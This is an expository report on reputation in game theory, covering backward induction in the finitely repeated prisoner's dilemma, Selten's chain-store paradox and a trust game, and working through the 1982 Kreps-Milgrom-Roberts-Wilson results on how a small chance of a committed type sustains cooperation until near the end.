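# Reputation under incomplete information: how a small chance of a principled player sustains cooperation until near the end

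## Why a known last round undoes cooperation, and what hidden motives change

In game theory, a player's reputation is the probability that other people currently assign to that player being of a certain kind, such as someone who always keeps promises. The theory of reputation under incomplete information covers repeated encounters in which at least one side is unsure of the other's motives. In its best-known result, from 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, writing in various combinations, showed that a small chance of facing a principled player can keep a selfish player cooperating until the last few rounds of a long game. Until then, the standard analysis was that selfish players should not cooperate even once if everybody knows when the dealings end and what everybody wants.

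### The prisoner's dilemma, solved from the end

Two players, Row and Column, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table below uses the payoffs from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), with 2 and −1 in place of the paper's letters. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
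|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns one more by defecting. Row gets 2 instead of 1 if Column cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. So two self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 0, though each would have earned 1 if both had cooperated.

Row and Column now play three rounds and add up their payoffs. Each sees the other's earlier moves, and both know there will be exactly three rounds. We number the rounds backwards, so round 3 is played first and round 1 last. Row can now try to encourage cooperation by offering to cooperate later if Column cooperates now. Game theorists test whether Column should believe this offer by using backward induction, which means solving the game from its last round to its first.

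Rounds are numbered backward, so round 1 is the last. Nothing follows it, so the players face the one-off game and both defect, whatever happened earlier. In round 2, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, which could be worthwhile only if it changed what the other does in round 1. It can't, because both will defect there anyway, so they also defect in round 2. The same reasoning leads both to defect in round 3. They end with 0 each, whereas steady cooperation would have brought them 3 each. The argument holds for any fixed number of rounds, so with 300 rounds the players forgo 300 each.

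But the argument assumes more than selfishness. In round 1, Row only has to know what is good for Row. In round 2, Row must also know that Column will defect in round 1 no matter what, which means knowing that Column is self-interested. In round 3, Row must know that Column knows this about Row. Each further round adds a layer, and for long games theorists assume all the layers at once, so that both players know the motives, both know that both know, and so on without end. They call this common knowledge. The economists of 1982 focused on this assumption, which is easy to overlook.

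Take away the fixed end, and there is no last round for the induction to start from: players who know each other's motives perfectly can cooperate indefinitely, because each would answer a defection by never cooperating again. The trouble is that too much then becomes possible, since, as Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains, almost any other pattern of play among patient players, permanent defection included, is then an equilibrium as well (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone). (A slight doubt about the number of rounds can also make room for cooperation, as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves, but that is a different route from doubt about motives.)

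### Selten's chain store

The German economist Reinhard Selten found the same unravelling in a setting where it is harder to accept. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published in a journal in 1978, he invented a story about a retail chain and its potential competitors, and warned readers not to treat it as a model of a real market.

The chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. A local competitor in each town decides, one town at a time, whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1 by investing the money elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves each with 0. Everyone sees every move.

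In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market and earns 2 rather than fighting and earning 0. The twentieth competitor foresees this and enters. In the nineteenth town a price war would cost the chain 2 and could not keep the twentieth competitor out, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

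Suppose the chain fights anyway. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, works through a case in which the chain starts a price war against each of the first seven entrants, earning nothing, and the next nine competitors stay out. After sixteen towns the chain has earned 45, already more than the 40 it would get by sharing the market in all twenty towns.

In one Nash equilibrium, the chain threatens to fight every entrant and nobody enters. The chain loses nothing by making this threat unless a competitor enters. But Kreps and Wilson (1982) explain in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that the threat is not credible, because fighting hurts the chain once a competitor has opened a shop. A competitor who sees this will open one. Backward induction therefore rules out every plan that depends on such a threat.

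Selten accepted the logic but did not believe that the result described what people do. He wrote of a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes a passage in which Selten admitted that he would fight early entrants himself if he were in the chain's place. In his experience, mathematically trained people granted that the induction was valid but would "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". For the prisoner's dilemma, one can explain the disagreement fairly easily by supposing that people come to like cooperating as they play, but it is harder to suppose that a retail chain comes to like price wars.

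Selten's own explanation was limited rationality. People decide partly by routine and partly by imagining how things will go, and only sometimes by strict reasoning, so someone can see the rational solution and still not act on it. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't change the theory of rational players, which has an awkward implication. According to the induction, the eighth competitor, who has just watched seven price wars, should expect a peaceful welcome, just as the first one did. Trockel explains that with full information there is nothing to learn, and the chain cannot persuade anybody that it is a fighter because everybody knows that it is not.

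Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should attach probabilities to every later choice in the game, as people do when deciding under ordinary uncertainty. Kreps and Wilson credit Rosenthal with first identifying the certainty assumed in Selten's model as its flaw. Real competitors do not know a rival's costs exactly and cannot rule out that its managers enjoy being tough.

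### The trust game

Price wars concern a reputation for aggression. For a reputation for keeping promises, this report uses a simpler game from here on. One player, the truster, decides whether to rely on another, the trustee. If the truster declines, both get 0. Otherwise, the trustee either honours the trust or betrays it.

| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Truster declines | 0 | 0 |
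| Truster trusts, trustee honours | *c* | 1 |
| Truster trusts, trustee betrays | −*l* | 1 + *g* |

The letters *c*, *l* and *g* stand for positive numbers. The truster gains *c* if the trustee honours the trust and loses *l* if the trustee betrays it, and the trustee gets *g* more by betraying the trust than by honouring it. The game closely resembles what Rasmusen calls the one-sided prisoner's dilemma, since only the trustee is tempted to cheat.

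Say the truster thinks the trustee will honour with probability *q*. Trusting then brings *qc* − (1 − *q*)*l* on average, and this is at least zero when

*q* ≥ *l* / (*l* + *c*) = τ.

The number τ is the trust threshold. If the truster loses as much from a betrayal as they gain from honoured trust, τ is one half. If they lose nine times as much as they gain, τ is 0.9, so they must be at least 90% sure that their trust will be honoured.

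Let the game run for a known number of rounds, with a new truster each time who has seen everything that went before, and let everybody know the payoffs in the table. In round 1, the last, a trustee who has been trusted takes 1 + *g* over 1. The truster expects this and declines. In round 2 the trustee knows that the last truster will decline whatever happens now, so honouring would throw away *g* for nothing. The second-to-last truster therefore declines as well, and so back to the start. Trust fails in every round. Over 20 rounds the trustee forgoes 20 and the trusters forgo 20*c* between them. (Putting the same truster in every seat does not help. A promise to trust the trustee in the last round, as a reward for good behaviour, is one that no sensible truster would keep.)

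In the chain store game, a fearsome reputation keeps competitors away, so the chain seldom has to defend it. The trust game differs because a trustee with a good reputation is trusted, and so faces the temptation *g* again in every round.

### Types, and how conduct changes beliefs

Suppose the trusters are uncertain what the trustee wants. The usual way to model this, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is to add a chance move before the first round that fixes the trustee's type. With a small probability the trustee is a committed type, who honours trust every time. Otherwise the trustee is an opportunistic type, with the payoffs in the table. Only the trustee learns the type, but everybody knows the odds. The prior is the probability that the trusters assign to the committed type before play begins. They revise this probability as the rounds go by, and the revised probability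 is the trustee's reputation.

Deterrence in the chain-store game can survive with less doubt than this. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that every competitor can know that the chain dislikes price wars, provided that each is unsure whether the others know it too. The chain's dislike of price wars must not be common knowledge.

Trusters revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible explanation of an event by how likely it made that event. Suppose the prior probability that the trustee is committed is 0.1, and an opportunistic trustee would honour trust in the present round half of the time. The trustee is trusted and honours. A committed trustee would have done so for certain, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An opportunistic one would have done so half the time, which contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The new reputation is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.18. If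 the trustee had betrayed, the reputation would have dropped to zero at once, because a committed type never betrays.

How much a kept promise raises the trustee's reputation depends on what an opportunist would have done. If opportunists always honour trust at this stage, the reputation stays at 0.1 no matter how often the trustee honours it. Theorists call this pooling, because both types act alike. If opportunists always betray at this stage, the types separate, and a single kept promise lifts the reputation to 1. The trusters are not fooled on average. In the example, they see trust honoured 55% of the time, which raises the reputation to 0.18, and betrayed 45% of the time, which lowers it to 0, so the average is still about 0.1 (0.55 × 0.18 + 0.45 × 0).

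The trusters' beliefs and the opportunists' plans depend on each other, so sequential equilibrium, the solution concept that Kreps and Wilson developed for such games, sets conditions on both. At every point in the game, including points that nobody expects to reach, each player's plan must be the best from there on, given that player's beliefs and the others' plans. The beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

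Bayes' rule does not apply when the players' plans give an event no chance of happening, because, as Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, it would require dividing by zero. The theorist then has to supply the belief. This is easy in the trust game, because only an opportunist ever betrays. In the chain-store game of Kreps and Wilson, a tough chain merely prefers fighting, so the theorist has more freedom, and some choices of belief support peculiar equilibria. In one of their examples, the chain is tough with probability two thirds, but a price war would lead the next competitor to lower that probability to one quarter, so even a tough chain does not fight. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that fighting never makes a chain look weaker.

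A game of two rounds shows how this works. Let τ be one half and the prior 0.6. Suppose trusters trust unless they have seen a betrayal, and an opportunistic trustee honours in round 2, which is played first, and betrays in round 1, which is played last. The first truster expects either type to honour, and so trusts. Because both types honour, the reputation stays at 0.6, above the threshold, and the last truster trusts too. The opportunist earns 1 + (1 + *g*) by honouring first and betraying afterwards. Betraying at once earns only 1 + *g*, because the last truster sees the betrayal and does not trust. Waiting is better by exactly 1 for any *g*, since the opportunist still collects the same *g* a round later. Each player's plan is therefore a best reply to the others, and a selfish trustee honours trust that nobody would have placed in it if its motives were known.

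With a prior of 0.6, though, the last truster would have trusted even a trustee with no record. The hard case is a prior of 0.1. If opportunists always honoured in round 2, the reputation would still be 0.1 in round 1, the last truster would decline, and the opportunists would have given up *g* for nothing. If they always betrayed in round 2, one kept promise would prove the trustee committed, so an opportunist would gain by keeping it. Neither plan is therefore an equilibrium.

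Yet people do cooperate in long games with a known end. Kreps and colleagues knew of a very large number of experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players commonly cooperated for at least some time and earned more than backward induction predicts. Selten had responded to the problem by giving up strict rationality. The 1982 papers kept strict rationality, self-interest and the fixed last round, and examined whether a small doubt about a player's motives could sustain cooperation over many rounds, even if it was too small to make anyone trust in a single round.

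## Tit-for-tat types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Kreps and colleagues proved in the *Journal of Economic Theory* that when there is a small doubt about one player's motives in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, calls this the first example of a reputation effect. A small doubt of the right kind makes early cooperation an equilibrium outcome and removes the outcome in which both players always defect.

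### The doubt about Row

Letters now replace two of the numbers in the payoff table. A player who defects alone gets *a*, and the other player gets *b*. Each cell again lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | *b*, *a* |
| **Row defects** | *a*, *b* | 0, 0 |

The temptation *a* is above 1 and the victim's payoff *b* is below 0, so defecting is the better move in any single round. Because *a* + *b* is below 2, the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. They play *N* rounds, numbered backwards as before, and each player's total payoff is the sum across rounds.

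Everybody knows that Column is self-interested. Row may be one of two types. With probability δ, Row is a committed type who can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the opening round and from then on repeating whatever Column did in the round before. Otherwise Row is opportunistic, so δ is Column's prior. (Mailath describes the doubt as running in both directions, but the theorem needs it only in one.)

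Tit-for-tat was a natural choice in 1982 because it had just won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Rasmusen recounts that 14 programs played one another in games of 200 rounds, and that tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, earned the highest total score. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entrants. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match and earned its points by cooperating often, so the tournaments do not show that it is the best strategy in general. But they make it more plausible that a few people might play tit-for-tat.

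Kreps and colleagues note that their results also hold, with a somewhat longer proof, if Row isn't restricted to tit-for-tat but has, with probability δ, unusual payoffs that make it the best strategy. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, builds an evolutionary model that generates the uncertainty about a player's type instead of assuming it.

The theorem is interesting only if the prior probability that Row plays tit-for-tat is small. If Column were nearly certain of facing tit-for-tat, Column would obviously cooperate until near the end, and Rasmusen objects that assuming many such players would assume the problem away. With a prior of 0.1 or 0.01, Column believes that Row is almost certainly an opportunist who would defect in a single encounter.

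### Exposure ends cooperation

The proof has eight steps, and it starts with the case where Row makes a move that the tit-for-tat type would never make. It is then common knowledge that both players are self-interested, so backward induction applies to the rest of the game as it would if there had been no doubt about Row's type. Both players defect in every remaining round and get 0.

An opportunistic Row could reveal its type either by defecting after Column has cooperated or by cooperating after Column has defected. It has no reason to cooperate after a defection. Doing so lowers Row's payoff in the current round, since defecting is always better within a round, and gains it nothing later, since Row earns 0 for the rest of the game once its type is known. So an opportunistic Row answers a defection with a defection, just as tit-for-tat does.

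Both types of Row retaliate, so retaliation doesn't change Row's reputation. Column can learn about Row's type only from how Row responds to cooperation, when an opportunist may be tempted to defect for the payoff *a* and accept the consequences.

### What Column can count on

Let *q* be Row's current reputation and *n* the number of rounds left, and suppose that Column cooperated in the previous round. One plan for Column is to cooperate until Row defects, and then defect for the rest of the game.

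If Row is the tit-for-tat type, this plan earns Column 1 in each of the *n* rounds. If Row is opportunistic, the worst that can happen is that Row defects immediately. Column then loses once, getting *b*, and gets at least 0 in every later round. On average the plan is therefore worth at least *qn* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which is a little more than

*qn* + *b*.

Column may well have a better plan, but Column must get at least this much in any equilibrium, because Column could always switch to the simple plan.

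Because of this lower limit, even a small doubt can have a large effect. The possible loss is a single *b*, however long the game, while the possible gain grows with every round that remains. Rasmusen works through a game of 10,001 rounds with a 1% chance that Row cooperates until Column first defects, then defects in every round after that. Take the worst case, in which Row otherwise defects in every round. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −1 (Rasmusen's payoffs are these times five), Column can expect about 99 from cooperating until Row defects or the last round arrives, compared with 0.02 from defecting throughout.

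Column can also recover from its own defections. If Column defected in the previous round, Row will defect in this one, whatever its type. Column can cooperate anyway, take *b*, and start the next round with a clean slate and with Row's reputation still at *q*. From there the simple plan is worth at least *q*(*n* − 1) + *b*, so Column can secure

*q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*

in total. This step relies on the forgiveness in tit-for-tat, which lets Column buy back cooperation for the price of one bad round.

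### Why an opportunist copies tit-for-tat

Row's conduct depends on its own payoff, which the proof works out from Column's. Suppose an opportunistic Row copies tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Column then does at least as well as it would against a Row who follows its equilibrium plan, because that plan can depart from tit-for-tat only by defecting on a cooperative Column, which hurts Column at once and ends cooperation for good. So Column still gets at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

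A player who copies tit-for-tat also cannot fall far behind. When Column defects on a cooperating Row, Column gets *a* and Row gets *b*. Row then defects until Column cooperates again, and in the round when Column does so the payoffs are reversed, with Row getting *a* and Column *b*. The two are now level. At any moment Row can be behind by one such exchange at most, or *a* − *b*. Subtracting this from Column's guaranteed payoff gives what an opportunistic Row can secure by copying:

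*q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.

Now take a round in which Row must respond to a Column who has just cooperated, with *n* rounds left including this one. If Row defects, it gets at most *a* in this round and 0 from then on. If Row cooperates, it gets at least *b* in this round. After that *n* − 1 rounds remain and Row's reputation has not fallen, so copying brings at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* more. Cooperating is certainly better if

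*b* + *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* > *a*,

which rearranges to

*n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) / *q*.

At the start of the game, *q* equals δ. As long as the inequality holds, both types of Row behave identically, so Column learns nothing about Row's type and *q* stays at δ. An opportunistic Row therefore plays as the tit-for-tat type would while more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ rounds remain.

This expression does not include *N*, the total number of rounds, because Row weighs a one-time gain of at most *a* against the value of future cooperation, which depends on how many rounds are left, not how many have passed. Adding a thousand rounds to the beginning of the game therefore adds a thousand rounds of copying.

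If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, the threshold is 5/δ + 2, which is 52 rounds when δ is 0.1 and 502 when δ is 0.01. With a prior of δ = 0.1 and 100 rounds left, defecting brings Row at most 1.5 over the rest of the game, while cooperating brings at least 6.3. With 52 rounds left, both bounds are 1.5, and we can no longer tell from them what Row does.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, the numbers used earlier for backward induction, the threshold is 82 rounds at δ = 0.1. An opportunistic Row therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 218 rounds of a 300-round game. If the chance of tit-for-tat is only 1%, the threshold rises to 802 rounds, more than the game's length, so the proof does not apply to any of the 300 rounds.

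A larger temptation or a worse loss for the victim also raises the threshold. If *a* is 10 and *b* is −9, mutual cooperation still beats taking turns defecting, but the threshold at δ = 0.1 rises to 562 rounds. The formula weights the victim's loss twice as heavily as the temptation because Row could be the victim more than once in the proof.

### Nobody is fooled

In the early rounds the two types pool, meaning that they play the same way. In a game of 1,000 rounds with *a* = 1.5, *b* = −0.5 and δ = 0.1, Row behaves impeccably for at least the first 948 rounds, and Column still assigns probability 0.9 to Row being an opportunist after them. Row behaves this way because any lapse would reduce its reputation to 0.

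Column cooperates with Row, who is probably only pretending to be principled, because the pretence benefits Column too. As Rasmusen observes, Row's true motives make no difference to Column until the pretence stops. Kreps and colleagues sketch a variant in which Column plays along even though Column almost certainly knows that Row is opportunistic, because Row is not sure that Column knows.

In this example, Row is opportunistic nine times out of ten, so both players are usually selfish. Even two selfish players cooperate for a long time, because Row's opponent cannot rule out that Row is the committed type.

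### How much defection is left

Row's copying does not by itself guarantee cooperation, since Column could defect in the early rounds and Row, following tit-for-tat, would then defect too. The seventh step of the proof limits how often this can happen.

Column knows that Row will play tit-for-tat until *M* rounds remain, where *M* is the threshold (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ. If Column cooperates until Row defects, it gets 1 in each of the first *N* − *M* rounds and takes the loss *b* at most once afterward, so it is guaranteed at least *N* − *M* + *b*.

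Early defections eat into this. Say that Column defects *m* times in a row and then goes back to cooperating. It gets *a* for the first defection, 0 for each of the others, and *b* in the round when it makes peace. Over these *m* + 1 rounds it has earned *a* + *b*, whereas steady cooperation would have earned *m* + 1. The cost per defection is at least 2 − *a* − *b* or 1, whichever is smaller. (This is where the condition *a* + *b* < 2 is needed, since without it a defection followed by an apology would cost Column nothing.)

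A Column who defected too often would end up with less than it could have guaranteed itself, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of Column's defections before the last *M* rounds is less than

(2*a* − 5*b* + 2δ) / (δ · min{2 − *a* − *b*, 1}).

Each of them provokes one defection by Row in the following round, so at most twice this number of early rounds can contain a defection. In the last *M* rounds anything may happen. Adding the two together gives a ceiling for the whole game:

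(2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ + 2(2*a* − 5*b* + 2δ) / (δ · min{2 − *a* − *b*, 1}).

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, each early defection reduces Column's payoff by at least 1, and the ceiling simplifies to 16/δ + 6. The table shows the results for different priors, with the last column for a game of 10,000 rounds.

| Prior δ | Rounds left when Row may stop copying | Most rounds with any defection | Rounds of mutual cooperation, at least |
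|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 166 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 102 | 326 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 502 | 1,606 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 5,002 | 16,006 | no guarantee |

Both thresholds are roughly proportional to 1/δ, so halving the prior roughly doubles them. However small the prior is, a long enough game will consist almost entirely of cooperation, but with a prior of one in a thousand, the game must last well over 16,000 rounds.

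### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

The ceiling applies to every sequential equilibrium, so the result is stronger than what theorists can say about games without a fixed end, where permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Mailath points out that people often speak of reputation in those games too, but there the term only describes an equilibrium that the theorist has picked. Under incomplete information, doubt about a player's type restricts every equilibrium and rules out permanent defection in a long game.

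A limit on the number of defections does not determine when they occur. Row never initiates defection before the last *M* rounds, but the proof allows a limited number of early defections by Column, each followed by Row's retaliation. These defections lower Column's payoff, but they could still be part of an equilibrium if both players' behavior in the final phase depends on whether Column defected earlier, and Column prefers the final phase that follows a defection.

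To rule out equilibria with early defections, Kreps and colleagues in their eighth step consider only equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. They argue that for any equilibrium with an early defection, there is another in which the players skip that defection and continue, and both gain. In the equilibria that are left, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ rounds remain. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, both players cooperate until 53 rounds from the end if the prior δ is 0.1, and until 503 rounds from the end if it is 0.01.

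Players can reasonably be expected to settle on an equilibrium that is better for both of them, but rationality alone does not require it. The prediction of unbroken early cooperation therefore depends on this extra assumption, while the upper bound on the number of defections holds without it.

Both conclusions also depend on tit-for-tat being the rule that Column thinks the other player might follow. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a shorter argument using a type that never forgives. They show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists, however, and warn that other types would support other outcomes. Kreps and colleagues found that cooperation is possible but no longer assured when each player is instead unsure whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation.

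### How loose the numbers are

This proof rules out defection only until 52 rounds remain. It does not predict that Row will defect at that point, and the actual final phase may be much shorter.

Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose, which they say "suggests the need for further work". In their example, *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and the prior is close to 1, so Column is almost certain of facing tit-for-tat. Column's best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so one would expect no other defection. The formula from the eighth step nevertheless gives a bound of 10 rounds.

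The slack comes from combining worst cases. The proof finds what Column can secure by assuming that an opportunistic Row will defect at the first opportunity. It finds what Row can secure by assuming that Column has just defected and must be the first to cooperate again, and that Row finishes the game one exchange behind. Players who are cooperating smoothly face none of these losses, but the proof counts all of them against Row before concluding that copying is worthwhile.

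Rasmusen mentions unpublished work by Robert Wilson on a related game, in which a firm fights entrants to its market until seven rounds from the end, even though the unusual type has a probability of only 0.008. In the prisoner's dilemma with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5, the same prior would give a threshold of 627 rounds. The games differ, so the seven-round figure can't be applied directly to the prisoner's dilemma, but the gap suggests that most of the 627 rounds are an artefact of the method.

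The looseness matters when we apply the theorem to games of ordinary length. *Revealed Reputations in Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which two players get $7 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $12 and the victim nothing. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 3 puts these payoffs on the scale used here, with *a* = 8/3 and *b* = −4/3. At a prior of 0.1 the threshold would be about 109 rounds, but the subjects play only 10, so the theorem would be compatible with either cooperation or defection in all ten. The subjects also move in turn rather than simultaneously, so the theorem does not strictly cover their game.

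A sharper answer requires working out how the players behave in the final phase: when an opportunistic Row first risks exposure, how likely it is to defect in each round, and how Column's beliefs respond. Kreps and colleagues did not attempt this for the tit-for-tat model, and they describe its play near the end as "very complex".

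## How reputation and betrayal evolve over the last rounds

The last rounds of Selten's chain-store game are simpler than those of the prisoner's dilemma, and Kreps and Wilson solved them exactly. For each round and reputation, they give the probability that a competitor enters and the probability that the chain fights. Their method also works for the trust game, including the hard case of a prior of 0.1, where opportunists can neither always honour trust nor always betray it in equilibrium.

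### Thresholds in the chain-store game

Kreps and Wilson rescale Selten's payoffs. In each town, the chain earns *a* if the competitor stays out, 0 if they share the market and −1 if the chain fights a price war, where *a* > 1. The competitor earns 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the chain shares the market, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, where 0 < *b* < 1. The prior is the probability that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing and so fights every entrant.

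A competitor that expects a price war with probability *f* gets *b* − *f* on average by entering, so it enters if *f* is below *b* and stays out if *f* is above *b*.

An opportunistic chain shares the market in round 1, because nobody is left to deter. Only a tough chain fights in that round, so the last competitor stays out if the chain's reputation is above *b*.

In round 2 an opportunistic chain can gain by fighting only if the fight leaves it with a reputation of at least *b*. If its reputation is already that high, it always fights. If its reputation *p* is lower, it can neither always fight nor always share, for the same reasons as the opportunistic trustee with a prior of 0.1.

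In equilibrium, the opportunistic chain therefore fights just often enough that a fight lifts its reputation to exactly *b*. The last competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/*a*. A fight thus gives the chain a 1/*a* chance of earning *a*, which is worth 1 on average. Fighting also costs 1, so the chain is indifferent too.

We can get the frequency from Bayes' rule. Since a tough chain always fights, the reputation after a fight is *p* divided by the overall probability of a fight, counting both types. For this to equal *b*, the overall probability must be *p*/*b*. The competitor in round 2 stays out if *p*/*b* is above *b*, which means *p* is above *b*². Going back another round gives *b*³, and in general the competitor in round *n* stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ. These thresholds shrink quickly as we move away from the end, so a reputation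 far too small to deter the last competitor can deter all the early ones.

Kreps and Wilson trace the play for *b* = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10. Through round 5, the chain would fight any entrant, whatever its type, so nobody enters and its reputation stays at 0.1. In round 4, an opportunistic chain would sometimes give way, but the overall chance of a fight if someone enters is still 0.8, so the competitor stays out.

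The competitor in round 3 enters because the chain's reputation, 0.1, is below the threshold of 1/8. An opportunistic chain fights one time in three. If it shares, everybody knows its type and the last two competitors enter as well. If it fights, its reputation rises to 1/4 and the competitor in round 2 is indifferent. If that competitor stays out, the chain has no chance to fight, so its reputation stays at 1/4, and the last competitor enters because 1/4 is below 1/2.

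With *b* = 1/2 and a prior of one in ten, the chain might give way in the last four rounds, but competitors enter only in the last three. With a prior of one in a thousand, the chain might give way in the last ten rounds, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. The seven rounds that Rasmusen reports for a prior of 0.008 fit the same formula, because (1/2)⁷ is about 0.0078. In a long game, the chain's average earnings per town approach *a* for any prior above zero, but are 0 if the prior is zero.

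### Is this the only equilibrium?

Kreps and Wilson prove that all sequential equilibria with plausible beliefs produce the same play, except when the prior exactly equals one of the thresholds. Beliefs are plausible if fighting never makes a chain look weaker.

The proof uses a counting argument. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most *b*. If the chain then fights, its reputation is multiplied by at least 1/*b*. With *b* = 1/2, the reputation at least doubles after each such fight, so if it starts at 0.1, this can happen at most three times before it would pass 1. A chain that always fights can therefore face only a few entrants, however many towns are in the game.

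An opportunistic chain that shares a market with an entrant even once permanently loses its reputation for fighting. Selten's backward induction applies from then on, and later fights don't change entrants' beliefs. Kreps and Wilson admit that this makes their result stronger, since the power of a reputation seems "positively related to its fragility".

### Chains that differ in the cost of fighting

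The mixing may look artificial, because the opportunistic chain is indifferent between fighting and not fighting, and it fights exactly one time in three only because any other frequency would upset the equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, built a model of the same situation in which no player needs to randomize.

In this model, every ordinary chain loses by fighting, but the cost varies and only the chain knows its own. Competitors also differ in what they could earn elsewhere. There is a small probability that the chain is a committed type that fights by rule, and another small probability that it always shares. In each round, an ordinary chain fights if its cost is below a cutoff. The cutoff falls as the end approaches, until no ordinary chain fights in the last round. By fighting, a chain shows that its cost is below the current cutoff,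 and this is its reputation. Competitors still cannot be sure what the chain will do next, but now because they do not know its cost.

Milgrom and Roberts reach results similar to those of Kreps and Wilson, and they prove that their model has only one sequential equilibrium without needing a separate plausibility condition. They also derive an upper limit on how many competitors will ever enter against a chain that always fights. Suppose every competitor could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would get from an uncontested entry. If a chain committed to fighting is about one thousandth as likely as an ordinary chain, at most 4 competitors enter. At one millionth the limit is 9, and at one billionth it is 14. The possibility that the chain always shares the market has no effect except to tempt some competitor into testing the chain early.

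Milgrom and Roberts also give an example with two competitors, in which the first stays out even though it knows for certain that the chain dislikes fighting, and the chain knows that it knows. The chain is unsure what the second competitor knows, and thinks it equally likely that this competitor can or cannot tell it apart from a chain that fights automatically. Fighting the first entrant costs the chain 0.2 and gives an even chance of keeping the second out, which is worth 1. The chain therefore gains 0.3 on average by fighting to influence the second competitor, so the first has good reason to fear a fight.

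### The trust game near its end

The calculation below illustrates Kreps and Wilson's method with the trust game, which they did not analyse. The payoffs *c*, *l* and *g* are the same in every round.

The trust threshold τ now takes the place of *b* in the chain-store game. In round 1 only a committed trustee honours, so the truster trusts only if the trustee's reputation is at least τ. In round 2 an opportunist with a reputation *p* below τ honours just often enough that honouring raises it to τ. The trustee then honours with overall probability *p*/τ, which is at least τ when *p* is at least τ². In round *n* the threshold is τⁿ, and the number of rounds in the final phase is the smallest *n* for which τⁿ is below the prior.

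With τ = 0.5 and a prior of 0.1, the final phase has four rounds. The table shows a trustee who has been trusted and has honoured that trust in every round so far.

| Round | Reputation before the round | Chance that the trustee honours | Chance that an opportunist honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
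| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A good record becomes evidence that the trustee is principled only from round 4, because both types behave alike before then. After that, each kept promise raises the trustee's reputation, but the reputation needed to justify trust rises at the same pace, because an opportunist has less reason to stay honest when fewer rounds remain. In round 1, the last round, the trustee is five times as likely to be principled as at the start, but the truster is still more likely to be betrayed than in round 5.

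In rounds 3, 2 and 1 the truster is indifferent between trusting and refusing, and refuses just often enough to make an opportunist indifferent between honouring and betraying in the round before. An opportunist who betrays in round 4 gets 1 + *g* now and nothing later. An opportunist who honours gets 1 now, so the expected payoff from the remaining rounds must be exactly *g*. The opportunist can get 1 + *g* if the next truster trusts and gets nothing if that truster refuses, so the next truster must trust with probability *g*/(1 + *g*) and refuse with probability 1/(1 + *g*). The same probabilities apply in each later round.

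Once a truster withholds trust, trust never resumes. A trustee whom nobody trusts has no chance to demonstrate trustworthiness, so the trustee's reputation stays the same while the reputation needed to be trusted in the next round rises. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a competitor who doubts the chain's toughness enters, which gives the chain a chance to fight and restore its reputation.

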